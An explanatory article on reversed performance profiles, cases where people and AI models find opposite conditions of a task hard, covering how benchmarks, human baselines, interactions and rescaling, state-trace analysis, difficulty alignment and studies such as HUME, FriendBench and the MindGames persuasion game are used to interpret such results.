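# Reversed performance profiles: when humans and AI models find opposite conditions of a task hard

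## What a reversed performance profile is

A reversed performance profile is a pattern in test results in which people and AI models do well under opposite versions of a task. Sometimes people find version A easier than version B, while models find B easier than A. In other cases, people do better than models on A and worse on B, regardless of which version each group finds harder. The models compared are mostly large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions and hold conversations. Many can also process images. The pattern matters for anyone who wants to interpret a model's test score as they would a person's, because two test-takers with the same total score can have quite different strengths.

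### A test with two conditions

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a benchmark as a standardised, often numerical, test or measure for comparing how AI systems perform on a fixed set of tasks.

A hypothetical benchmark has 100 questions about bus travel, each set in an invented town and each with four possible answers. A typical question is which bus to take from the hospital to the harbour with the fewest changes. Every question comes in two versions, with the bus network shown as a map in version A and as a written list of routes and stops in version B. Everything else stays the same. Each version is a *condition*, meaning a version of a task that differs from the others in a single controlled respect.

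The score in each condition is the percentage of correct answers. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the problems with AI testing, describes a benchmark's metric as a way to summarise a model's performance, usually in a single number. That number means little unless we know what score guessing would produce. A test-taker who picks at random among four answers gets 25% right on average, and this is the *chance level* of the bus test. A score slightly above it is weak evidence of any ability, since about one random guesser in seven would get 30 or more of the 100 questions right. With two possible answers, the chance level would be 50%. If a task is a game or a conversation with no fixed list of answers, researchers have to estimate the chance level, for example by simulating a player who moves at random.

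A *human baseline* gives the score a second point of comparison. It is the scores of a described sample of people on the same test that the models take. The description is part of the baseline because different groups, such as bus drivers and tourists, would score differently. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading the quality of benchmarks, awards full marks on this point only if the makers report how well people did and explain how they obtained the figure. It also asks them to specify whether the people were average or expert. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.) It also recommends that people work under the same conditions as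 the AI system, with the same instructions, answer format and access to outside tools. If only the model may use a route planner, for example, the test no longer compares how well people and the model read maps.

A group's *performance profile* is its set of scores across all the conditions of a task. For example, a group of people who average 80% with maps and 60% with lists has the profile 80–60. These scores are averages, so some people in the group may well do better with lists.

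### Four patterns in four numbers

The results of an experiment with two groups and two conditions can be summarized in four percentages. The table below compares an invented human profile on the bus test with the profiles of four invented models.

| Pattern | People: A (map) | People: B (list) | Model: A (map) | Model: B (list) | People's lead in A | People's lead in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
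| Parallel profiles | 80% | 60% | 70% | 50% | +10 | +10 |
| Gap that widens without crossing | 80% | 60% | 70% | 30% | +10 | +30 |
| Lead reversal | 80% | 60% | 90% | 30% | −10 | +30 |
| Order reversal | 80% | 60% | 50% | 75% | +30 | −15 |

In the parallel pattern, the model scores ten points below people in both conditions, and both score twenty points lower with the list than with the map, so the model behaves like a somewhat weaker group of people. When the gap widens, people still score higher in both conditions and both sides still do worse with the list, but the model's score drops by forty points instead of twenty.

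In a *lead reversal*, humans beat models in one condition and models beat humans in another. The model that scores 90% with the map and 30% with the list is ahead of people on the map and far behind them on the list. The list is still harder for both, since people also do worse with it. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, found a lead reversal in a persuasion game. OpenAI's o1-preview (September 2024) beat people when the game displayed what the listener knew and wanted, but people beat o1-preview when the persuader had to find this out by asking.

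An *order reversal* means that humans score higher in A than in B while models score higher in B than in A. People score twenty points lower on the list than on the map, while the model scores twenty-five points higher, going from 50% to 75%. This invented model also shows a lead reversal, because it overtakes people on the list. A weaker model that scored 40% on maps and 55% on lists would trail people in both conditions but still show an order reversal. Somebody who checked only who scored higher in each condition would miss it.

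Both definitions come down to comparing signs. Write H(A) and H(B) for the human scores, and M(A) and M(B) for the model's.

- There is an order reversal when H(A) − H(B) and M(A) − M(B) have opposite signs.
- There is a lead reversal when H(A) − M(A) and H(B) − M(B) have opposite signs.

*Reversed profile* is the general name for either.

Experimenters usually report a broader quantity, the *interaction*, which measures how much the difference between conditions differs between the two groups. In percentage points it is [H(A) − H(B)] − [M(A) − M(B)], which gives 0, −20, −40 and +45 for the four rows of the table. Both kinds of reversal always produce an interaction, but so does the widening gap, which involves no reversal. Readers can't identify the pattern from the size of the interaction alone. The lead reversal and the order reversal in the table have interactions of nearly the same size,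 40 and 45 points, although people and the model find the same condition harder only in the lead reversal. When a paper reports "a significant interaction between condition and group", readers therefore still need the four scores to know which pattern it found.

The usual statistical vocabulary does not fully settle the question either. *Testing Interactions in Multinomial Processing Tree Models*, a paper on statistical models of mental processes, calls an interaction ordinal when one factor has an effect in the same direction at every level of the other, even if the effect is stronger at one level. The widening gap is ordinal for both factors, because the list is harder for both groups and people lead in both conditions. The lead reversal is ordinal for the effect of condition, because the list is harder for both groups, but not for the effect of group, because people lead in one condition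 and trail in the other. Two researchers could correctly describe the same four numbers in opposite terms, so it helps to give order reversals and lead reversals separate names.

Some of these patterns are also stronger evidence than others. Garcia Marques et al. (2014), using a distinction that the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus drew in 1978, point out that some interactions are inherently ambiguous. The widening gap is a standard example, since a gap of ten percentage points near the top of a scale may not represent the same difference in ability as a gap of ten points in the middle.

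A single overall score would hide most of this. People average 70% over the two conditions. The model with the parallel profile and the model with the lead reversal both average 60%, so a benchmark that published only totals would rank them equally. But the first model shows the same pattern as people with slightly lower scores, while the second does better than people with maps and gets a score with lists that lucky guessing could produce.

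### Why the conditions should belong to one task

The idea that different things are hard for people and machines long predates language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox.

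Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives a plain example. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but easily draw a box around every cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but didn't match people at finding cats until the 2010s. It is hard to learn much from this contrast because the two tasks differ in the form of the input, the form of the answer, the knowledge they require, the amount of practice people get and the kinds of error that are possible. Any of these differences could explain why people and computers find opposite tasks hard.

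Whether arithmetic is harder than finding cats in photographs also depends on which problems and photographs the tester chooses. Testers will conclude that people find arithmetic easy if they set two-digit multiplications, but hard if they set ten-digit ones.

The bus test avoids much of this. Both conditions use the same hundred questions, answers and scoring, so picking unusually hard towns makes both conditions harder. If scores differ between A and B, and the researcher has controlled for details such as the order in which people saw the two versions, then the change from map to list caused the difference. This leaves far fewer possible explanations than the comparison of multiplication and cats, but it is still uncertain which part of the change matters, since the map has small labels to make out and the list has more words to read. A careful researcher might add a third condition, a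 map with large labels, to separate the effect of reading small print from that of using a spatial layout.

Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), raises a different objection to comparisons between unrelated tasks, which is about how the tasks are chosen. He sorts all possible tasks into four boxes, by whether they are easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI. Many tasks are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright an image is, and nobody writes papers about them. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or hit songs, and these attract little serious work because there is hardly any progress to report. Researchers talk about the other two boxes, which hold tasks like playing soccer, which people can do and AI so far can't, and tasks like searching the web, which AI finds easy and people find hard. Anyone who looks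 only at those two boxes will find that what is hard for people is easy for AI, whatever the full set of tasks would have shown. Narayanan concludes that Moravec's paradox reflects what the AI community considers worth working on, and that nobody has ever tested it as a general rule. His argument doesn't dispute the contrast between sums and cats in Erdil's example, but it does undermine generalizing from a handful of such examples to a law about people and machines.

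An experiment with two conditions is less exposed to this objection, because the researcher tests A and B together and reports both scores, whatever they are. But if researchers tend to publish the tests on which people and models diverge, and not those with parallel profiles, the published cases will make reversals look more common than they are. Each case may still be sound, but the published cases can't be used to estimate how often reversals occur.

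A performance profile is easy to confuse with what Burnell and colleagues call a *cognitive profile*. Theirs covers ten broad faculties, including memory, reasoning and attention, and rates an AI system on each by the percentage of people it outperforms. Comparing each faculty with the human distribution avoids part of the problem of scale. A cognitive profile is useful for finding where a system is weak compared with people, but it is less suited to finding which feature of a task accounts for the weakness, because it compares different tasks.

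### Three questions about any reported reversal

The reversal may not be real, because the four percentages are estimates from a limited number of questions and people. If the human baseline came from ten volunteers who each answered five questions, the order of their 80% and 60% scores could easily flip if the study were repeated. The reversal could also have arisen because the people had shorter instructions than the model or gave up halfway through the long lists.

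A reversed profile can have different causes. A model that scores 50% with maps may be poor at planning routes, or it may plan routes well but have trouble reading the labels, in which case the map has tested its vision. Psychologists use the term *task demands* for what a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. The pattern of scores can rule out some explanations without further experiments, and an order reversal rules out more of them than a widening gap does, but the same four scores will usually still fit several explanations.

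A reversed profile can change what a score tells us about performance on other versions of a task. Suppose a bus company has used the map version for years to choose staff for its information desk, and has found that people who do well on it also cope with written timetables. The company then gives the map version to the model from the third row of the table, which scores 90%, better than the average person. Based on its experience with people, the company would expect the model to do well with timetables too, but it would score 30%.

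## What the pattern of scores can show on its own

If the four scores from the bus test are accurate, the simplest explanation to try is that the map and the list each have one level of difficulty that is the same for people and models.

### One difficulty for everyone

People and a model may cope differently with the same difficulty, so each has its own curve linking difficulty to accuracy. The only requirement is that neither curve ever rises as difficulty increases. In the example of an order reversal, people score 80% with the map and 60% with the list, while the model scores 50% and 75%. One shared difficulty cannot produce these numbers:

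1. People score higher with the map. Their accuracy never rises with difficulty, so the map must be the easier condition.
2. The model's accuracy never rises with difficulty either, so the model must do at least as well with the map as with the list.
3. The model scores 25 points lower with the map, so at least one of the assumptions is false.

The curves can have any shape, including flat stretches. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* (Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues, 2026) compares such a measure to a barometer whose needle sometimes sticks but never systematically moves the wrong way.

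If people and the model share a single scale of difficulty, an order reversal means that one group scores higher as difficulty increases, which needs an explanation. This could happen if a model reasons at length about questions that look hard and only briefly about ones that look easy. A single property of the conditions could also affect the two groups in opposite ways. If extra text tires people but helps the model, the amount of text alone could explain all four scores, but it would not be a difficulty that people and the model share. The scores do not identify the property responsible, and the section "Testing whether a reversal comes from a different mechanism" compares the possible causes.

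A lead reversal is compatible with one shared difficulty. In the earlier example, people again scored 80% with the map and 60% with the list, but the model scored 90% and 30%. The list can be harder for both, with the model's accuracy falling more steeply. Suppose accuracy in both groups follows the S-shaped logistic curve that statisticians often use for test scores, with the map at difficulty 0 and the list at difficulty 1. The two curves then cross at a difficulty of about 0.4, where people and the model would both score 73%.

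A lead reversal does rule out a stricter account, in which each group has one level of ability, each condition has one level of difficulty, and accuracy depends only on the gap between them. Under that account, the more able group would lead in every condition. So a model that shows a lead reversal can't simply be a stronger or weaker version of the average person.

### How a change of scale can remove an interaction

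A gap between human and model scores that widens without the scores crossing is weaker evidence than either reversal. For example, people might score 98% with clearly printed lists and 95% with badly printed ones, while a model falls from 80% to 60%. Bad printing lowers people's scores by 3 points and the model's by 20, so the model looks far more sensitive to it.

The interaction almost vanishes in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. People drop from ln(98/2) = 3.89 to ln(95/5) = 2.94, a fall of 0.95, and the model drops from ln(80/20) = 1.39 to ln(60/40) = 0.41, a fall of 0.98. If we compare the relative increase in errors instead, bad printing hurts people more. It multiplies their error rate by 2.5 (from 2% to 5%) but only doubles the model's (from 20% to 40%).

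Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, explained why this happens. Psychologists who measure how often people recall a word usually want to know about something they can't observe, such as how much information remains in memory, and they rarely know the curve that links the two. Loftus used a hypothetical experiment in which forgetting seemed faster in one learning condition than in another, and applied four possible curves to it. The difference remained under two of them, disappeared under the third and changed direction under the fourth. Knowing only that the curve is S-shaped does not help, because some parts of an S-curve stretch differences and others compress them.

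In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) illustrate the problem with a drive of 100 kilometres. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but the same 10 km/h increase from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. They call an interaction *removable* if it can disappear when scores are rescaled in a way that keeps higher scores higher. They also found that experimental psychologists remained generally unaware of the issue 33 years after Loftus's paper, so readers are likely to meet published interactions that depend on the choice of scale.

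Sometimes the measured scale is the right one. *To transform or not to transform*, a paper on reaction times, gives the example of younger adults who respond in 600 milliseconds after a related word and 700 after an unrelated one, while older adults take 780 and 910. The older group responds 130 milliseconds faster after a related word and the younger group 100, but this difference disappears on a logarithmic scale because both groups speed up by the same proportion. The paper notes that raw time is still correct for researchers who take reaction time as a direct measure of how long mental operations last. Similarly, a bus company that wants to know how many passengers will get wrong directions should use percentages. The same percentages can mislead somebody who uses them to compare how strongly bad printing affects two hidden abilities.

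Both kinds of reversal are crossover interactions in Loftus's sense, so no increasing rescaling applied to all four scores can remove them. But Loftus assumed that the same rescaling applied to every score, and people and models may need different ones. Suppose an automatic marker wrongly rejects a fifth of the model's correct answers because of their formatting. In the lead reversal, the model's scores with the map and the list drop from 90% and 30% to 72% and 24%, and it no longer outscores people when both use the map. In the order reversal, the model's scores drop from 50% and 75% to 40% and 60%, but it still does better with the list. An order reversal depends only on comparisons within each group, so it remains even if each group has its own increasing rescaling.

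| Pattern | One increasing rescaling for both groups | A separate increasing rescaling for each group | What the pattern excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widening gap | Can disappear or change direction | Can disappear or change direction | Neither account of difficulty |
| Lead reversal | Survives | Can disappear | One difficulty per condition, with groups differing only in overall ability |
| Order reversal | Survives | Survives | Any single difficulty shared by both groups |

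This protection can fail if the marker rejects more answers in one condition than in the other. The rescaling then differs between conditions, which can create or hide an order reversal.

With at least three groups and three conditions, scores that never cross can also produce an interaction that no single rescaling of all the scores can remove. The numbers below are from an example in Loftus's paper, with people and two models as the groups.

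| | Condition A | Condition B | Condition C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Model 1 | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Model 2 | 10% | 35% | 55% |

Everyone finds A hardest and C easiest, and people score highest in every condition. Suppose that some rescaling turns every score into the sum of a group's ability and a condition's easiness. People in B beat Model 1 in C, by 70% to 65%, so people's ability plus the easiness of B exceeds Model 1's ability plus the easiness of C. Model 1 in A also beats Model 2 in B, by 45% to 35%. Adding the two inequalities cancels Model 1's ability and the easiness of B, so people in A should beat Model 2 in C. But they trail by 50% to 55%. The scores therefore fail a test called *double cancellation*, which rules out the same strict account as a lead reversal does. The groups could still share a single difficulty, with a different curve for each group.

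### Double dissociation and reversed association

Psychologists faced the same problem of inference when they compared patients with brain damage. One patient may read concrete words such as "table" better than abstract words such as "truth", while another reads abstract words better. This pair of opposite impairments is called a *double dissociation*. It has the form of an order reversal, with the patients as the groups and the kinds of word as the conditions. Neuropsychologists traditionally treated such findings as strong evidence that the mind has separate systems for the two tasks.

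Other double dissociations, without opposite orderings, occur when one factor affects task X but not task Y, and another factor affects Y but not X. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that a single process can produce this pattern. For example, one skill might be measured with an easy test and a hard test. A beginners' course raises scores on the easy test but leaves scores on the hard test near zero. An advanced course raises scores on the hard test but barely changes scores on the easy test, which are already near 100%. These results could suggest that the courses train different skills, although both train the same one.

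Dunn and Kirsner proposed a more demanding pattern, the *reversed association*, which they defined as any nonmonotonic relation between two tasks, meaning that scores on the two move in the same direction between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. On the bus test this would require a third condition, such as a map with large labels. Suppose people score 85% with the large-label map, 80% with the ordinary map and 60% with the list, and the model scores 60%, 50% and 75%. Both do better with larger labels, but only people do better with the ordinary map than with the list.

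Whether this extra condition is necessary depends on the assumptions. Kadlec and van Rooij point out in *Beyond Existence* that if performance on both tasks rises with the underlying process, a single pair of conditions with opposite orders is enough to reject a one-process explanation. Two conditions are therefore enough for an order reversal if difficulty lowers accuracy for both people and models. The third condition helps when that assumption is in doubt. A property that always helps models and hinders people would put all three conditions in opposite orders, and the large-label map breaks that pattern.

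Kadlec and van Rooij also show that a reversed association does not prove that the underlying processes are independent. In their counterexample, performance is p − p², so the second term depends entirely on the first. Performance rises from 0.16 at p = 0.2 to 0.25 at p = 0.5, then falls back to 0.16 at p = 0.8. Extra detail in a bus list might affect one group this way, adding useful information at first and then making it harder to find.

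### State-trace analysis

Donald Bamber's *state-trace analysis*, from 1979, turns this reasoning into a graph. Each condition is a point, with its score on one measure on the horizontal axis and its score on the other on the vertical axis. If both measures rise with one underlying quantity, a single curve that never falls can pass through all the points. If no such curve fits, even allowing for noise, one such quantity is not enough to explain the scores.

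Some well-known dissociations do not pass this test. *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* (Jarvis, Keage and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed two influential studies of theory of mind, the ability to understand behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires and other mental states. In one, people with psychopathy and people with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, did worse than healthy people at judging what others felt, but not at judging what they believed. The averages of all five groups in that study still fitted a single rising curve, within the limits of noise. Jarvis and colleagues then analysed answers from 114 older adults about what characters in short videos were thinking, feeling and doing. Those data clearly departed from a single curve, so the method can also find evidence for more than one underlying quantity.

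Langsford, Stephens and colleagues (2019), in *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments*, found something close to a lead reversal between people's ratings of how acceptable sentences were and their ratings of how confident they were that the grammar was sound. People were more lenient about certain agreement errors when rating acceptability, and more lenient about several clauses nested inside one another when rating grammar. The two ratings still plausibly rose and fell together across sentence types, so one underlying factor could explain both. But in the paper's simulations, the test often failed to detect two factors when the correlation between them was above 0.9.

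The same kind of graph can compare people with a model. Jarvis and colleagues put two tasks on the axes, and each point in their reanalysis was a group of people. Here the axes are people's accuracy and the model's accuracy, and each point is a condition. In an order reversal, the line between the two conditions slopes downward. In a lead reversal, it slopes upward but crosses the diagonal of equal accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues make a similar distinction for measures of perception, where comparing points with the diagonal requires both measures to be on the same scale, but identifying a downward slope does not.

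The underlying quantity also has a different meaning when people are compared with a language model. When one person does two tasks, it can be a state of that person, such as how well they remember a word. People and a model share only the questions, so the quantity has to be the difficulty of the condition. A downward slope shows that no single ranking of difficulty holds for both groups, but it is not evidence of two processes inside people or inside the model. For example, the slope could be downward if people depended entirely on the layout of the bus network and the model entirely on the size of the print.

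An upward slope is poor evidence that people and the model work alike, because two unrelated test-takers would by chance rank two conditions the same way half the time, and three conditions the same way one time in six.

Averages can also hide the order that most people show. Jones, Pincham and colleagues (2020), in *Fleeting Perceptual Experience and the Possibility of Recalling Without Seeing*, warn that averaging can turn several monotonic data sets into a nonmonotonic one, or the reverse. Suppose 60% of people score 65% with maps and 70% with lists, while the other 40% score 95% with maps and 45% with lists. The human averages are then 77% for maps and 60% for lists. A model that does better with lists shows an order reversal against these averages, although most people share its order. Jones and colleagues analysed each participant separately and then combined the evidence. A human–model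 study can similarly report how many people and how many models show each order.

### The objection from single networks

*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) challenged the inference that a double dissociation implies separate systems. Plaut trained a single neural network to map written words to their meanings. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, so they relied more on the network's feedback connections. Damage to those connections impaired concrete words more, while damage to the forward connections impaired abstract words more. The network therefore showed a double dissociation even though it had no separate module for either kind of word.

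*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* raises a different worry, also based on a network with a single mechanism. If researchers damage many copies of a network at random, a few will show opposite impairments by chance, and the paper attributes the apparent double dissociations to these extremes of a bell curve. Nick Chater, a cognitive scientist, concludes that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, cannot reliably reveal the structure of the mind, and that researchers should judge each case on its merits, together with other evidence.

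Plaut's result is a good reason not to infer separate modules from an order reversal. It does not weaken the argument about shared difficulty, because the two damaged networks did worse on opposite kinds of word, depending on the type of damage, so no single ranking of difficulty applied to both. An order reversal between people and a model likewise supports the conclusion that no single ranking applies to both, but not that separate modules are involved.

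Luck can produce a reversal in AI tests. A model that is equally good with maps and lists will still score in the opposite order to people about half the time. A researcher who tests 26 models and reports the most striking result will probably find a reversal. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the model and conditions in advance, or by repeating the test on new questions.

### From two conditions to many

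A test with hundreds of questions will almost always contain some pairs whose order of difficulty is reversed between people and models. Measuring *difficulty alignment*, which is how closely the order of difficulty of conditions or questions for people matches the order for models, is then more useful. Researchers usually measure it with Spearman's rank correlation. They rank the questions from easiest to hardest for each group and compare the ranks. The result is 1 for identical orders, 0 for no overall tendency to match and −1 for exactly opposite orders. Without ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of questions and d is the difference between a question's two ranks.

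Suppose people rank five conditions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a model ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The model agrees closely with people overall, but two of the ten pairs of conditions are order reversals. A lead reversal has no effect on the correlation, because the correlation doesn't depend on whether people or the model score higher.

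Even a model that found exactly the same questions hard as people do would not reach a measured correlation of 1, because both sets of scores contain noise. Researchers can estimate the human part of the noise by splitting the sample of people at random into two halves and correlating the halves' scores across questions. If this split-half correlation is 0.6, the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), gives a reliability of 0.75 for the full sample. The highest correlation that a noise-free model could expect is then about √0.75, or 0.87. If the model's scores are as noisy as the human ones, the ceiling falls to 0.75, and a measured correlation of 0.6 is already four-fifths of the way there. (These corrections are exact for ordinary correlations and approximate for ranks.)

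*Error consistency* compares two individual test-takers, question by question. It asks whether they are right and wrong on the same questions more often than their overall accuracy would lead one to expect:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person gets 80 of 100 questions right and a model gets 70. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, so the expected agreement is 62%. If they are actually both right on 62 questions and both wrong on 12, the observed agreement is 74%, and kappa is (0.74 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62), or about 0.32. A kappa of zero would mean no more overlap than chance, and a negative value would mean that the two tend to fail on different questions. Kappa can't exceed 0.74 here, because two test-takers with different accuracy must disagree on some questions.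 The kappa between two people is therefore a better standard of comparison than 1.

### Moderate agreement in HUME

*HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) measured difficulty alignment across a varied set of language tasks. People and nine language models from 2025 classified texts, ranked documents by relevance and rated how similar two sentences were. Over 19 combinations of task and language, the rank correlation between human and model scores was 0.52. For individual models it ranged from 0.30 for Mistral Small to 0.57 for GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-Coder. People and models therefore tended to do well on the same tasks, but there were many exceptions.

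It is hard to tell how much of the remaining disagreement is real. English tasks had two human annotators and tasks in other languages had one, with 20 to 50 items per task, so there is no good estimate of the ceiling. On a task of naming the emotion in a short text, the two annotators agreed only 52% of the time. The tasks also use different kinds of score, so 90% for ranking documents is not the same level of success as 90% for classifying texts, and some of the correlation may come from the scoring.

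One of the exceptions looks like an order reversal. When judging whether a text was positive or negative, people scored 95% in Arabic and 77.5% in English, while GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 92.5% in Arabic and 100% in English. But each language had only 40 texts, so GPT-5's scores differ by three answers. The human scores come from one Arabic annotator and two English annotators who often disagreed with each other, and the 95% confidence intervals for these scores overlap. These results justify a larger test but are far too weak to reject a shared difficulty.

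### Opposite biases in FriendBench

*FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had a firmer human baseline. It used 20-second clips from 96 conversations, half between people who knew each other and half between strangers. All the pairs were playing the same ice-breaker game, so the topic revealed little about whether they knew each other. About 90 people read transcripts, a second group of about the same size heard the audio, and a third group watched the video with sound. In each format, 25 to 35 people rated each clip. The researchers gave the same task to 26 models from seven companies.

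The best model and the majority vote of the human raters did not differ reliably in accuracy in any format, but they differed greatly in which pairs they got right. With transcripts, the human majority correctly identified 59.6% of the familiar pairs and 42.6% of the strangers. The best text model, a small one from OpenAI, correctly identified 20.8% of the familiar pairs and 91.7% of the strangers. If the two kinds of pair count as conditions, this is both an order reversal and a lead reversal. However, neither the people nor the model did reliably better than guessing on transcripts. The model mostly answered "strangers", while the people leaned slightly toward judging pairs to be familiar.

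Signal detection theory separates such a preference from the ability to tell the two kinds of pair apart. In video, sensitivity (d′), which measures that ability, was almost the same for the human majority (1.16) and the best model, one of Google's Gemini models (1.12). The criterion, which measures the preference for one answer, was close to neutral for people (0.06) and well towards "strangers" for the model (0.77). So the second factor behind a reversal can be a habit of favouring one answer, without any difference in what the two groups can perceive.

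The opposite biases also hid agreement about individual conversations. For transcripts, the correlation between human accuracy and the models' pooled accuracy was only 0.20 across all 96 clips. When Girard and colleagues calculated it separately for familiar pairs and strangers, it rose to 0.61. People had scored higher on familiar pairs and models had scored lower, which masked their tendency to find the same conversations hard within each class. Separating the classes made less difference for audio, where the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.58, and for video, where it rose from 0.34 to 0.44. In a puzzle study covered under "Pictures, text and spatial layout", the pooled correlation even changes sign.

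Error consistency can be distorted in the same way. In FriendBench's audio test, Mistral's Voxtral called every pair familiar, while Alibaba's Qwen audio model answered "strangers" on every clip it answered. Exactly one of the two models was right on each of those clips, so their kappa is −1, the value for perfectly opposite difficulties, even though neither model distinguished friends from strangers.

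## Persuasion with known and unknown mental states

People and o1-preview each led in one condition of MindGames, a persuasion game that Moore and colleagues built to test theory of mind while avoiding two weaknesses of the usual tests. In the best-known test, the false-belief task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, somebody moves the marble to a box, and the test-taker says where Sally will look for it. The test-taker can answer correctly by applying the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without thinking about what Sally believes. The test-taker also only observes, whereas people mostly use theory of mind while dealing with each other.

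MindGames tests *planning theory of mind*, the ability to plan actions that change someone's behavior by changing their mental states. A player has to find out what another player knows and wants, then say things that will change that player's choice.

### How the game works

One player, the persuader, has eight messages to convince another, the target, to choose one of three policy proposals. In one scenario, the proposals are about regulating language models. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged three things: the speed of development, public trust, and safety and control. The persuader knows all nine of these facts, and the target knows five. The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each of the three things, and picks the proposal with the best total score under those preferences.

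The target in the original game is a program. OpenAI's GPT-4o classifies each message by whether it states a fact about the proposals or asks what the target knows or wants. The program then replies with scripted sentences. It answers questions truthfully and accepts the facts it is given, but it gives information only when asked, and rhetoric has no effect on it. If two proposals tie, it keeps the one it preferred first.

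Moore and colleagues chose the numbers so that the target initially prefers a proposal that the persuader doesn't want. If the target learns all nine facts, it switches to another proposal that the persuader doesn't want. To win, the persuader must reveal two of the four facts the target is missing and withhold the other two.

The table below is based on one of their examples, with invented values for the effects they leave out. The persuader wants proposal A.

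| Proposal | Development speed (target dislikes it) | Public trust (target likes it) | Safety and control (target is indifferent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lowers (target doesn't know) | No effect | Raises |
| B | Lowers (target doesn't know) | Raises (target doesn't know) | Lowers |
| C | Raises (target doesn't know) | Raises | No effect |

1. At the start, C has one point because it raises public trust, and A and B have none. The target prefers C.
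2. The persuader says that A lowers development speed. A gains a point and ties with C, so the target stays with C.
3. The persuader adds that C raises development speed. C falls to zero and the target switches to A. The persuader wins by stopping here.
4. If the persuader also says that B lowers development speed and raises public trust, B has two points and the target chooses B. The target now knows everything, so nothing can bring it back to A.

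In the REVEALED condition, the persuader's screen shows the target's likes and dislikes and the five facts the target knows, so a single well-chosen message can win. The HIDDEN condition removes this panel, so the persuader has to ask what the target knows and likes before deciding what to say. In the example, the same two sentences would have counted against A if the target had liked fast development.

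To estimate the chance level, Moore and colleagues imagined a persuader who states facts at random. Two of the nine facts must come up, two must not, and five make no difference. If the persuader draws n facts, with repeats allowed, the probability of winning is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the probability of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the probability of then drawing both useful ones. Their product is highest at six draws, at 7.5%. The researchers rounded this up to 10% for their statistical tests.

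A persuader in REVEALED can beat this figure by guessing. The screen shows which four facts the target lacks, and one of the six possible pairs of those facts wins, so picking a pair at random wins 17% of games.

### People against o1-preview

Moore and colleagues recruited 124 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Each person played up to five games in different scenarios and earned an extra dollar for each win. The participants played 199 games in REVEALED and 202 in HIDDEN, and o1-preview played about 200 in each.

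In the REVEALED condition, people won 22% of games and o1-preview won 78%. In the HIDDEN condition, people won 29%, which was 11 percentage points more than o1-preview (p = 0.006). Both leads are statistically significant, so the lead clearly reversed between the two conditions.

o1-preview's exact score in HIDDEN is less clear because the numbers in the text conflict. The 11-point lead implies a score of 18%. The paper also gives o1-preview's gain from HIDDEN to REVEALED as 68%, which would imply 10%, and elsewhere puts its usual score in HIDDEN at 20%. About 18% fits best, because with 200 games on each side, 29% against 18% gives a test statistic close to the reported one (z = 2.75), while 29% against 10% would give about 4.6. The guide to the project's code, *Mind Games*, by jlcmoore, also describes o1 as doing "decently well" in HIDDEN, which would be an odd way to describe 10%.

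An order reversal would also require people to find HIDDEN easier than REVEALED. They won more often in HIDDEN, with about 59 wins against 44, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). Moore and colleagues had predicted that people would do better in REVEALED, where they could see the target's mental states. They also had to rerun the human REVEALED games later because of an error, so the two human scores come from different periods and possibly from somewhat different groups of people. The order reversal is therefore unproven, and the section "Designing a human baseline that can detect a reversal" gives the number of games needed to settle it.

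Part of o1-preview's large lead in REVEALED comes from people making poor use of the display. They asked the target about all its knowledge and preferences in about 40% of games in both conditions, although in REVEALED the answers were already on the screen. Their average score in REVEALED was 22%, not far above the 17% expected from picking two missing facts at random. A persuader has to track up to 17 pieces of information, and Moore and colleagues suspect that many participants never fully understood the instructions. Some people lost every game and others won all five.

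The reversal did not appear in every model. o1-preview is a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, won about 70% of its games in REVEALED. GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, which are not reasoning models, won 20% or less and did not outperform people in that condition. In HIDDEN, all the models did about as badly as o1-preview.

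### Telling before asking

The transcripts show where o1-preview went wrong in HIDDEN. Its first message revealed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people. People began by asking about roughly 1.7 things the target might know and one of its possible preferences, while o1-preview asked about 0.6 of each. The models asked about all of the target's knowledge and preferences in at most 23% of games.

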